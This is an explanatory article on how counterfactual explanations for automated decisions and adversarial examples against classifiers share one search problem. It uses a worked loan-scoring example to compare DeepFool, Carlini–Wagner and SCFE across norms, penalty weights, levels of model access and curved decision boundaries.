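# Counterfactual search and adversarial examples: one search problem, and how access to the model changes it

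## What is being searched for, and what the searcher can see

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how the facts of their case would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to decide it differently. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a panda that looks unchanged to any human viewer but that the model labels as another animal. Lawyers and computer scientists developed counterfactual explanations to help people who face automated decisions, while adversarial examples come from research on the security and reliability of software. Both involve searching for a small change to the input that changes the model's decision, and the difficulty of the search depends heavily on how much of the model the searcher can see.

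### A refused loan application

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose that a bank uses one to sort loan applications into those it accepts and those it refuses, and that it describes each applicant by two numbers, or features: income, x₁, and savings, x₂. The bank's units make one unit of income and one unit of savings equally large changes. From the two features the classifier computes a score,

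f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10,

and the bank accepts every applicant whose score is 0 or more.

The applicant in this example has x = (1, 1). Her score is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so the bank refuses her. The decision carries much less information than the score, because an applicant who scored −0.01 or −9 would also be refused.

The inputs at which the decision changes form the decision boundary. Here the boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, and applicants on or above it get their loans. The same definition applies to an image classifier, where the features are the brightness values of thousands of pixels and the boundary is usually a curved surface in a space of thousands of dimensions.

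The applicant can reach the line in many ways. One more unit of income takes her to (2, 1), and 0.75 more units of savings take her to (1, 1.75). Smaller increases in both take her to (1.36, 1.48). All three points score exactly 0. The perturbation is the changed input minus the original, so the three perturbations are (1, 0), (0, 0.75) and (0.36, 0.48).

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how we measure length. Straight-line distance, or the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. By this measure the mixed change is the smallest, at 0.6, compared with 0.75 for savings alone and 1 for income alone. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. By that measure the mixed change has a length of 0.84, so changing savings alone is the smallest, at 0.75. An adviser at the bank might well prefer that answer, since the applicant would have to change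 only one thing. The L∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single feature. It suits images, where a change that stays tiny in every pixel is hard to notice.

The choice of units matters as much as the choice of norm. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the paper that brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, gives an example. It used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades, and searched for changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48, a search by plain squared distance returned a grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. The search had counted a point of grade average the same as a point on the exam, although grade averages span a far smaller range. Rescaling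 each feature by its spread changed the result to a grade-point average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature. For the bank's score it is (3, 4), so adding a tenth of a unit of income raises the score by 0.3, and adding the same amount of savings raises it by 0.4. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest for a given straight-line distance. Because the bank's score is a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every applicant. In a neural network it varies from one input to the next, so a searcher must recompute it after each step.

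### Explanations for applicants, errors in image classifiers

In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one at £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change before the next attempt. The customer doesn't need to know how the model works for any of this, which is an advantage because the workings are hard to explain. Even the small network for the law students had 941 weights.

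Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that the advice holds only if the classifier is still the same when the customer applies again. Freiesleben (2020) adds in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that a person who spends five years raising her salary will also be five years older, and her age may then count against her.

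The idea behind these statements comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who analysed sentences of the form "if S were the case, Q would be the case" in 1968 and 1973. On their account, such a sentence is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of a closest world and replaced the world with a list of input features. They also cite earlier computer science work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who explained why a classifier labelled a web page "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the label.

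Wachter and colleagues had a partly legal motive. Scholars were then arguing over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues held that it contained no legally binding one. European case law has since moved towards their proposal. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on a judgment of that February, describes an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer has a right to an explanation he can understand and use to challenge the decision, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, telling him how far different data would have changed the result, could be appropriate, but did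 not require one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network labelled correctly, chose a different label, and searched for the closest image that the network would give that label. They printed a set of altered pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1.

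A second experiment showed how much the direction of a change matters. Szegedy and colleagues covered images of handwritten digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, and the network still labelled 51% correctly. When they searched for changes that would cause errors, distortions about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A classifier can therefore do well on ordinary test images, and even on badly spoiled ones, yet give different labels to two pictures that a person cannot tell apart. The title of a theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), indicates that later work has not solved the problem.

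Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they lie in improbable "pockets" of the input space that random sampling rarely hits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy instead attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear score, small changes to many features can add up to a large change. If both features in the bank's score rise by 0.01, the score rises by only 0.07. A linear score with 10,000 features and weights of about the same size would rise by about 350 if every feature moved by 0.01 in the helpful direction. Freiesleben reports that Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin later showed that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. A linear score is still useful for learning how the search works, but it doesn't capture everything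 that happens in a deep network.

The field is also older than its name. A survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute (2025), traces early cases to 1988, and to 2004, when two research teams found adversarial examples for linear spam filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks independently of Szegedy's group. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Fabio Roli complained that work on deep networks kept rediscovering what the security community already knew. Serban and colleagues repeated the complaint in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020).

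Wachter and colleagues connected the two lines of work. They cited DeepFool, an attack whose inventors had defined an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that changes its classification, and remarked, "Essentially, this is a counterfactual by a different name." The two search problems have the same mathematical form, but researchers dispute whether their solutions are the same kind of object. Only an adversarial example has to receive a wrong decision. If the applicant actually saves more and reaches (1, 1.75), the bank may be right to accept her. In Freiesleben's contrasting case, an applicant gets a loan by reporting two more pets than she owns.

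Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that standard gradient-based methods for explaining image classifiers are prone to return adversarial examples instead. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the overlap between counterfactuals and adversarial examples to make models more robust, by generating counterfactuals during training and reusing some of them as adversarial examples.

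### Gradients, scores or decisions

How anyone finds such an input depends on what the model's owner lets them see. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use, and their division works equally well for explanations. A searcher with gradient access can read the model's parameters and compute how the score changes with each feature. With score access, she can only submit inputs, but she receives a confidence value (a score or a probability) with each decision. With decision-only access, she submits inputs and receives only the decision. A query is one input and the answer to it.

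Suppose the bank's software turns scores into probabilities with the common logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), so that a score of 0 corresponds to 50%. Adding 0.1 to the applicant's savings then looks quite different at each level.

| Access | Seen at (1, 1) | Seen at (1, 1.1) | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Score −3, gradient (3, 4) | Score −2.6, gradient (3, 4) | The developer of the model |
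| Scores | Refused, 4.7% | Refused, 6.9% | A customer whose interface returns probabilities |
| Decisions only | Refused | Refused | An applicant who hears yes or no |

The developer knows which way to change the inputs before trying anything. The customer has to try changes, but she sees a number each time. Adding 0.1 to income instead of savings gives 6.3%, so she learns that savings count for more. The applicant learns only that both attempts are still refused, and in real life each of her queries would be another loan application.

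Access to scores varies by product. Brendel and colleagues wrote that deployed systems rarely reveal confidence values, but NIST describes cloud services that host a model and return labels or confidences to paying users. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* imagines an attacker with similar access, who sends images to a classifier over the web and gets classifications back.

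Much of the literature speaks of white-box, grey-box and black-box access, but these terms are imprecise, so it is safer to state what the searcher can see. White-box access nearly always includes gradients if the model has any. A decision tree has none, so methods for trees read its branches instead. "Black box" usually covers both score access and decision-only access, which the table shows are very different. "Grey box" has no settled meaning. NIST can use it for an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, apply it to partial views of the internals and to log-probabilities, which are a form of confidence value. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access of a company that runs someone else's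 model and holds the logs and prompts but not the weights.

Freiesleben observed that attacks tend to assume more access to the model than explanation methods do. This is surprising, because a bank that explains its own decisions owns the model and can compute gradients, while an attacker is usually an outsider. The evidence about attacks is good: Brendel and colleagues found in 2017 that most existing attacks relied on detailed information about the model, such as its gradients. NIST sensibly explains that researchers study all-knowing attackers to test a system against the worst case.

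The tendency looks weaker for explanations. Freiesleben relies here on a survey by Verma and colleagues, which lists 29 methods for generating counterfactuals. Ten need only the model's predictions, nine need gradients, eight need the complete internals, and two can use either predictions or gradients. So 17 of the 29 need more access than an outsider normally gets. These include the method in "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" by Wachter and colleagues. The customer who receives the explanation doesn't need access to the model's internals, but Wachter and colleagues computed their counterfactuals with ADAM, an optimiser that uses gradients. Prediction-only methods can still appeal to a bank with full access, because they work on any kind of model and don't require anyone to disclose it.

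Freiesleben's premise that explainers can usually see everything also holds better for some explainers than for others. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside experts who test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities often get only black-box access, and *AI Forensics* describes the same limit for regulators who arrive after an incident. An outside auditor who wants to know what would have changed a decision may therefore have to search with the same tools as an attacker.

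## Writing the problem down: one objective for two purposes

An adviser who wants to help the refused applicant and an attacker who wants to fool the bank's classifier can start from the same line of mathematics. If x is the original input, x′ the changed one and d a distance, both of them want to

minimise d(x, x′), subject to the model deciding x′ differently from x.

Mathematicians call this a constrained problem because it involves minimizing a quantity under a condition that every candidate must meet. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses it to define an adversarial perturbation, with straight-line distance as d. *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms* (Xu and Wu, 2024) uses it to define the best counterfactual and leaves the choice of distance open. Otherwise the two definitions match term for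 term.

An adversarial example usually requires the new decision to be wrong, which has to be checked separately because neither definition includes the correct decision. The method in *Counterfactual Training* skips this check and treats a counterfactual as an adversarial example whenever the perturbation is small enough.

If we set error aside, the two problems have solutions in the same cases, whatever the shape of the boundary. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives a formal version of this. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that, if changed, can change the decision. Within any fixed distance, such an explanation exists only if an adversarial example does. The refused applicant has neither within a straight-line distance of 0.5, but has both within 0.6.

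Explainers and attackers also restrict which inputs the search can return. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. Wachter and colleagues needed a similar restriction for their law student data, which coded race as 0 or 1, because an unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result.

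### Three solutions for the refused applicant

The condition in the constrained problem is hard to search with, because a decision either changes or doesn't, which leaves no slope to follow. DeepFool avoids this by treating the score as linear and solving the problem directly. The other two methods replace the condition with a penalty, which they add to the distance and which is large when the decision is far from changing. For the bank's linear score, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, all three methods can be worked out by hand.

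The applicant at (1, 1) scores −3 and needs to gain 3. Under straight-line distance she should move exactly along the gradient, w = (3, 4). Moving by t times the gradient means a perturbation of (3t, 4t), which raises the score by 3 × 3t + 4 × 4t = 25t. She therefore needs t = 3/25 = 0.12. The perturbation is the mixed change found earlier, (0.36, 0.48), with a length of 0.6. In general the step is

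δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) w,

where δ is the perturbation and ‖w‖ is the length of the gradient, here 5. For a neural network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recompute the gradient and repeat the step until the label changes. They also multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps can end exactly on the boundary. This would take the applicant to a score of 0.06, although her bank already accepts a score of 0.

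Carlini and Wagner minimise a sum instead:

‖δ‖² + c × ℓ(x′).

The number c is the penalty weight. Of the seven functions they tried for ℓ, a hinge was the most effective. It equals the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the desired class's score, or 0 if no other class scores higher. A model with two classes can give "accept" a score of f and "refuse" a score of −f. When "accept" is the desired class, the hinge is max(0, −2f), which equals 6 at (1, 1).

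If the applicant again moves by t times the gradient, the sum is 25t² + c(6 − 50t) until she reaches the boundary at t = 0.12. This is lowest at t = c, so with a weight of 0.06 she moves halfway, to a score of −1.5, and the bank still refuses her. With a weight of 0.12 she moves exactly to (1.36, 1.48). Any larger weight has the same result, because past the boundary the hinge is 0 and further movement only adds distance. The threshold weight depends on how the hinge is scaled. With max(0, −f), it would be 0.24.

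Wachter and colleagues square the gap between the score and a target y′, and minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here λ is the penalty weight. With squared straight-line distance and a target of 0, the sum is λ(25t − 3)² + 25t². It is smallest at t = 3λ/(1 + 25λ), where the score is −3/(1 + 25λ). The score approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

| Penalty weight | Score reached with the hinge | Score reached with the squared penalty |
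|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 0.12 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.115 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.012 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.0012 |

Every entry in the last column is a refusal. Even at a weight of 100, where the applicant has gone 99.96% of the way, an adviser would be wrong to tell her that this is enough.

The simplest remedy is to aim slightly past the boundary. With a weight of 1, a target of 0.12 brings the applicant to a score of exactly 0. With a target of 0.01, she crosses once the weight reaches 12. Carlini and Wagner similarly use a setting, κ, for how far the desired class must lead. If κ = 1, the bank's score must reach 0.5, and the perturbation grows to (0.42, 0.56), with a length of 0.7. They set κ to 0 in their own attacks.

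Wachter and colleagues increased the weight step by step until the result was close enough to the target. Their second experiment, on a network that predicted the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage, shows how close that was. They asked what would have to differ for a woman to have a risk score of 0.5, and the answers they printed all give a score of 0.51. If the women started above 0.5, as one would expect of people at high risk, these answers fall just short of the target, as the applicant's did.

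### Exact and inexact penalties

The two penalties differ in how fast they fall as the last of the missing score is gained. Gaining g units of score adds g²/25 to the applicant's squared distance, so by the time she has gained nearly 3 units, each further unit adds about 0.24. The hinge penalty falls by 2c for each unit gained, however few are still missing. If 2c is at least 0.24, closing the gap always lowers the objective, which explains the threshold of 0.12 for c. The squared penalty falls at a rate of 2λ times the gap, so it falls more slowly as the gap closes. With λ = 1, the rate has dropped to 0.23 when 0.115 units are missing, and at that point a further small gain in score would add as much to the squared distance as it takes off the penalty.

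The figure of 0.24 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, which is the rate at which the smallest achievable squared distance grows as the required score rises. A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem, and inexact if the solutions match only as the weight goes to infinity. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. Diouane, Gollier and Orban (2025), in *Nonsmooth Exact Penalty Methods for Equality-Constrained Optimization*, say the practical benefit is that the weight has to rise only a finite number of times where Lagrange multipliers exist.

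The hinge penalty is exact, but its gradient jumps at the boundary, and Diouane and colleagues note that researchers in smooth optimisation typically scorn exact penalties. The squared penalty is smooth, but a large weight makes the objective's curvature uneven. At a weight of 100, the applicant's objective curves 2,501 times as sharply along the gradient as across it, so no single step size suits both directions.

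Carlini and Wagner wrote that their penalised problem is equivalent to the constrained one because some suitable c exists. This is true for the hinge on the bank's score, but a squared penalty would not guarantee it. In their tests, the choice of c mattered more than the hand calculation suggests. On handwritten digits, values of c below 0.1 rarely changed the label, while values above 1 always did but made the perturbations larger than necessary, because gradient descent then moved quickly towards the new label and did little to keep the distance small.

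### The distance decides the advice

So far, distance has meant straight-line distance, the L2 norm, but a general rule covers other norms too. The perturbation has to satisfy 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 3. By Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, its smallest possible length is the missing score, 3, divided by a matching norm of the gradient, (3, 4). For the L1 norm, the matching norm is the gradient's largest entry, 4, so the length is 3/4. For the L2 norm, it is the gradient's ordinary length, 5, so the length is 3/5. For the L∞ norm, it is the sum of the entries, 7, so the length is 3/7. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same rule to adapt DeepFool to other norms.

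| Norm minimised | Perturbation | L1 length | L2 length | L∞ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 0.75) | **0.75** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| L2 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.84 | **0.60** | 0.48 |
| L∞ | (0.43, 0.43) | 0.86 | 0.61 | **0.43** |

The rule confirms that the savings-only change is the smallest possible under L1 and the mixed change is the smallest under L2. Under L∞, the smallest change is a new one that moves both features by 0.43, because moving the second feature as far as the first does not increase the distance.

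Wachter and colleagues thought their choice of distance set their work apart from the research on attacks. They complained that none of the standard attack papers used appropriate distances, and that most tended to make small changes to many variables. They recommended the L1 norm, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. For the law student in the earlier example, the rescaled L1 search left the grade-point average unchanged and changed only the exam score, from 48 to 32.4, so the explanation is much shorter.

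The squared penalty still leaves the applicant short of the target under the L1 norm. With a weight of 1, she would raise her savings by 0.72 and score −0.125.

According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), existing explanation methods differ mainly in how they define closeness. Some change as few features as possible, while others allow many changes if the total stays small. For adversarial attacks, Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for L2, L∞ and L0 (the number of pixels changed). They declined to say which distance is best, since none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. The shared objective is therefore a family of objectives, and two methods can be expected to agree only if they use the same distance.

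### When the methods provably agree

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) asked in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* when an explanation method and an attack return the same point. For linear scores and straight-line distance, they compared the squared penalty, which they call SCFE, with the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool.

Their notation hides a trap. They put λ in front of the distance, while Wachter and colleagues put it in front of the squared gap. A penalty weight of 100 is therefore a distance weight of 0.01. In terms of the distance weight λ, the SCFE perturbation is

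δ = m / (λ + ‖w‖²) × w,

where m is the target score minus the current one. For the applicant this is 3/(λ + 25) times (3, 4), which agrees with the calculation above: at λ = 1 she ends at −0.115.

As λ shrinks towards 0, the perturbation approaches (0.36, 0.48). If the target is 0, this is DeepFool's step. It is also the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack if c = m/‖w‖², which is 0.12 for the applicant. The equivalence therefore holds in a limit and for particular settings. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) likewise describes it as something that can happen in particular regimes, such as limiting cases.

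Pawelczyk and colleagues (2021) made a stronger claim in an earlier preprint of the paper, but it is wrong. They dropped a factor of 1/λ when simplifying the formula for δ and got mλ/(λ + ‖w‖²) × w, which would move the applicant further as the weight on distance increases. From this they derived an "optimal" setting, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), at which SCFE supposedly lands exactly on the boundary. For the bank's score, this λ is 25/24, and the correct formula gives a perturbation of (0.3456, 0.4608) and a score of −0.12, so the bank refuses her. They also noted that the optimal weight can be negative when the gradient is short, which should have warned them of the error, because a negative weight would reward distance.

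The published version has the correct formula and states the equivalence as a limit, but it still contains two smaller errors. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that λ increases until the target is reached, although a weight on distance has to decrease. They also give the Carlini–Wagner perturbation as c × w for every c, but this is true only up to the threshold. At c = 1, their expression would move the applicant 5 units, to a score of 22, whereas the true minimum is still (0.36, 0.48).

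They also proved upper bounds on the distance between the points that the methods return, which are correct but can be extremely loose. With λ = 1 and c = 0.12, the SCFE and Carlini–Wagner points for the applicant are 0.023 apart, while the bound, read with the usual matrix norm, is 14.4. With λ = 0.01, the points are only 0.00024 apart, but the bound rises to about 1,500. The bound grows without limit in exactly the case where the methods coincide, because it allows for movement across the gradient that neither method makes. An intermediate step in the appendix gives a much better result. For a linear score, with c below the threshold, the distance is exactly |m/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c| × ‖w‖.

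### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on three public datasets about people. Adult has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants and the decision whether to release them on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, whose score is linear, and a small neural network on 80% of the records. The networks were correct in 84% of cases on Adult, 85% on COMPAS and 72% on German Credit.

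They took people with an unfavourable prediction from the remaining records and searched for changes that would make it favourable. Besides the three gradient-based methods, they ran an explanation method called C-CHVAE and an attack called NAE (natural adversarial examples). Both search through a generative model so that their results stay near the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie.

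No bound failed on any of the datasets. For the logistic regressions this was guaranteed, because the score is linear and the inequality is a theorem. For the neural networks, the bound relied on a local linear approximation, so it could have failed, but a loose bound is easy to satisfy. The gap between the bound and the measured distance was relatively small on German Credit and larger on the other two datasets.

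The rank correlations are more informative. For each person, they ranked the features by the change that each method made, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for the neural networks:

| Explanation method and attack | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE and Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
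| SCFE and DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SCFE and NAE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and Carlini–Wagner | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Every row pairs an explanation method with an attack, so the two methods always have different purposes. Agreement is high when both use gradients directly or both use a generative model, and clearly lower when one uses gradients directly and the other uses a generative model. On this evidence, a method's search procedure predicts its answer better than its purpose does. The near-perfect agreement in the last row is expected, because C-CHVAE and NAE shared the same generative model in these tests.

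A rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so two methods could agree perfectly on the order and still end at different points. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also counted how often the methods' results nearly coincided, and found that SCFE matched DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner more closely than it matched NAE.

For logistic regression, the theory predicts that all three gradient-based methods move along the same gradient, so their rankings should agree perfectly. The measured correlations were between 0.88 and 0.95, and on COMPAS and German Credit the neural networks, to which the theory applies only approximately, had correlations as high or higher. Software is the likely cause. The ADAM optimiser used for SCFE adjusts the step size for each feature separately, and a search that stops early can end up off the straight path. Limits on the allowed feature values can also bend the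 path.

The design of the experiment also favours agreement. To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues used straight-line distance for all the methods and let every feature change, including age and gender. This is a reasonable way to isolate the objectives, but the distance measure and the features that can change are the two things an adviser would most want to choose for herself. With the L1 norm that Wachter and colleagues recommended, the applicant would get (0, 0.75), which is 0.45 away from DeepFool's answer, or three quarters of the distance to the boundary.

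### Curved boundaries and ties

The theorems assume a linear score, and most models worth explaining or attacking are not linear. The usual defence is that a smooth function is approximately linear over short distances, but the nearest crossing of the decision boundary may be too far away for that approximation to hold.

Suppose that the bank adds 10(x₁ − 1)² to the score of anyone with an income above 1. The score at (1, 1) is still −3 and the gradient is still (3, 4), so DeepFool's first step is still (0.36, 0.48). This step raises the score to about 1.3, which changes the decision, and the search ends with a perturbation of length 0.6. But the shortest step across the boundary is now about (0.37, 0.14), with a length of only 0.39, because extra income now raises the score more. The hinge objective with a weight of 0.12 has its minimum at that shorter step. The two methods agreed on the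 straight boundary, but here they give the applicant different advice, even though the score and gradient at her starting point are the same in both cases.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, though they believe it usually comes close. Carlini and Wagner found some evidence that linear approximations suit real networks. They took the first 1,000 test images from each of two standard collections and followed the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The score of the new class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. However, this test covers only one line per image, so it would miss a closer decision boundary in another direction.

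The same caution applies to distance estimates. The length of DeepFool's first step, |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient, is an estimate of the distance to the boundary that takes little computation. For the applicant in the curved-boundary example, the estimate is 0.6 and the true distance is 0.39. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) uses an estimate of this kind, together with a measure of how many examples of the desired class lie nearby, to predict how easily a search will find a counterfactual.

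A boundary with bends or corners can also have several closest points. For example, a bank might accept anyone with an income of at least 2 or savings of at least 2. An applicant at (1, 1) is equally far from meeting either condition. If her income were a hundredth higher, the closest counterfactual would be to earn more, and if her savings were a hundredth higher, it would be to save more. These small differences barely affect the distance, but they switch the advice between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Xu and Wu describe this effect and argue that it is unfair to blame the explanation method for it. They propose judging a method's stability by how much the distance changes when the input changes slightly. That is a sensible test of the method, but an applicant's advice can still reverse when the method passes it.

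Ties are harmless for an attacker, who needs only one input that works, but they matter more for an explanation that claims to follow Stalnaker and Lewis. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out that the philosophers' account refers to all the closest worlds, so a faithful explanation has to list every closest input with a different decision. They measure distance by the number of features changed. On the original bank's score, the applicant can succeed by changing either feature alone, so the full explanation would be "an income of at least 2, or savings of at least 1.75". SCFE, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack would not produce this explanation because each returns a single point.

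Listing every closest input can take a lot of computation, or be impossible if there are infinitely many. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a more modest kind of explanation, which gives some features new values, keeps others at their old ones, and guarantees the changed decision whatever values the remaining features take. The definition doesn't require a linear score or a distance. In their tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations were practical to compute and generally required no more feature changes than popular methods that return a single point.

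## Searching with gradients, and noticing when they mislead

A searcher who sees only scores can still estimate a gradient. For the refused applicant at (1, 1), she gets the score at that point, then the score with slightly higher income, then the score with slightly higher savings. These three evaluations are enough to estimate both slopes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the same method needs 150,529 evaluations per gradient, and a search may need hundreds of gradients. Someone with access to the model's internals can compute each gradient with about as much computation as a few evaluations.

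### What a gradient costs

A neural network computes its score through a long chain of simple operations, and each operation has a known derivative. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which neural network researchers call backpropagation, runs the chain forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the output to the inputs, multiplying the derivatives.

For the bank's linear score, the forward pass at (1, 1) gives a score of −3 and then a probability of 4.7%. The backward pass starts with the slope of the probability, which rises by 0.045 per unit of score. The score rises by 3 per unit of income and 4 per unit of savings, so multiplying gives probability slopes of 0.136 for income and 0.181 for savings. The program computed 0.045 once and used it for both features. In a deep network, the features share nearly all of the computation in this way, so adding more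 of them takes little extra computation.

Computing the whole gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the work of computing the function itself, and that constant doesn't depend on the number of features. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, calls this the cheap gradient principle. It credits the result to Nesterov, K. V. Kim and B. V. Cherkassky, and lists related ideas by other researchers from 1964 onwards. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often about 4 to 5.

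*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* also includes timings for a formula from physical chemistry. With 8 variables, estimating the gradient from differences between function values took 6.9 times as long as one evaluation, and the reverse mode took 2.2 times as long. With 50 variables, the figures were 28.6 and 2.0. The reverse mode is also exact, whereas estimates from differences have rounding error if the step is small and error from curvature if it is large. However, the reverse mode needs more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass has used them.

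A searcher can sometimes get a gradient without reading the parameters. Bouchet and Vidal (2025) point out in *Optimization by Directional Attacks* that most neural network software provides backpropagation as a ready-made function, which works even if the user doesn't know the network's structure. An owner who hides the weights may therefore still expose the gradients.

### DeepFool on a curved boundary

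DeepFool repeats its linear step until the decision changes, recomputing the score and gradient each time. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps toward the nearest one.

On a straight boundary the first step is exact. To see what happens on a curved one, suppose that the bank changes its score to

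f(x) = x₁x₂ − 4,

so that it accepts applicants whose income multiplied by their savings is at least 4. The applicant at (1, 1) again scores −3. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) at her starting point and has a squared length of 2. DeepFool therefore moves her by 3/2 times (1, 1), to (2.5, 2.5). The score there is 2.25, the bank accepts her, and the search ends.

The closest point on the boundary is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. DeepFool's answer is 2.12 away, which is 50% too far, and its final multiplication by 1.02 adds a little more. The slope grew as she moved, so a step based on the slope at the start was too long. If the program ignores the change of decision and keeps applying the same formula, it corrects the error quickly:

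| Step | Point | Score | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.25 | 2.121 |
| 2 | (2.05, 2.05) | 0.2025 | 1.485 |
| 3 | (2.0006, 2.0006) | 0.0024 | 1.415 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool with two classes is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. In this example, each step replaces a coordinate t with the average of t and 4/t, which is the ancient method for finding the square root of 4.

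This example is easier than most because the applicant's income and savings are equal, so every step stays on the same diagonal. For an applicant at (1, 2), who is off that diagonal, the closest crossing is at (1.64, 2.43), a distance of 0.776.

| Method | Point reached | Distance from (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, stopping at the first crossing | (1.80, 2.40) | 0.894 |
| DeepFool, then halving back towards (1, 2) | (1.70, 2.35) | 0.784 |
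| Repeated steps, each the shortest from the latest point | (1.71, 2.33) | 0.788 |
| Repeated steps, each the shortest from (1, 2) | (1.64, 2.43) | 0.776 |

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) uses the method in the second row. It notes that DeepFool's answer usually lies past the boundary, so it searches the line between that answer and the original input by repeated halving. This removes most of the excess distance here with a few extra evaluations, but it can't correct the direction. The method in the third row converges to a point on the boundary without checking whether it is still moving toward the closest one. At each step in the last row, the program approximates the boundary with a straight line at the latest point, then finds the point on that line closest to the original applicant. Here, this converges to the right answer.

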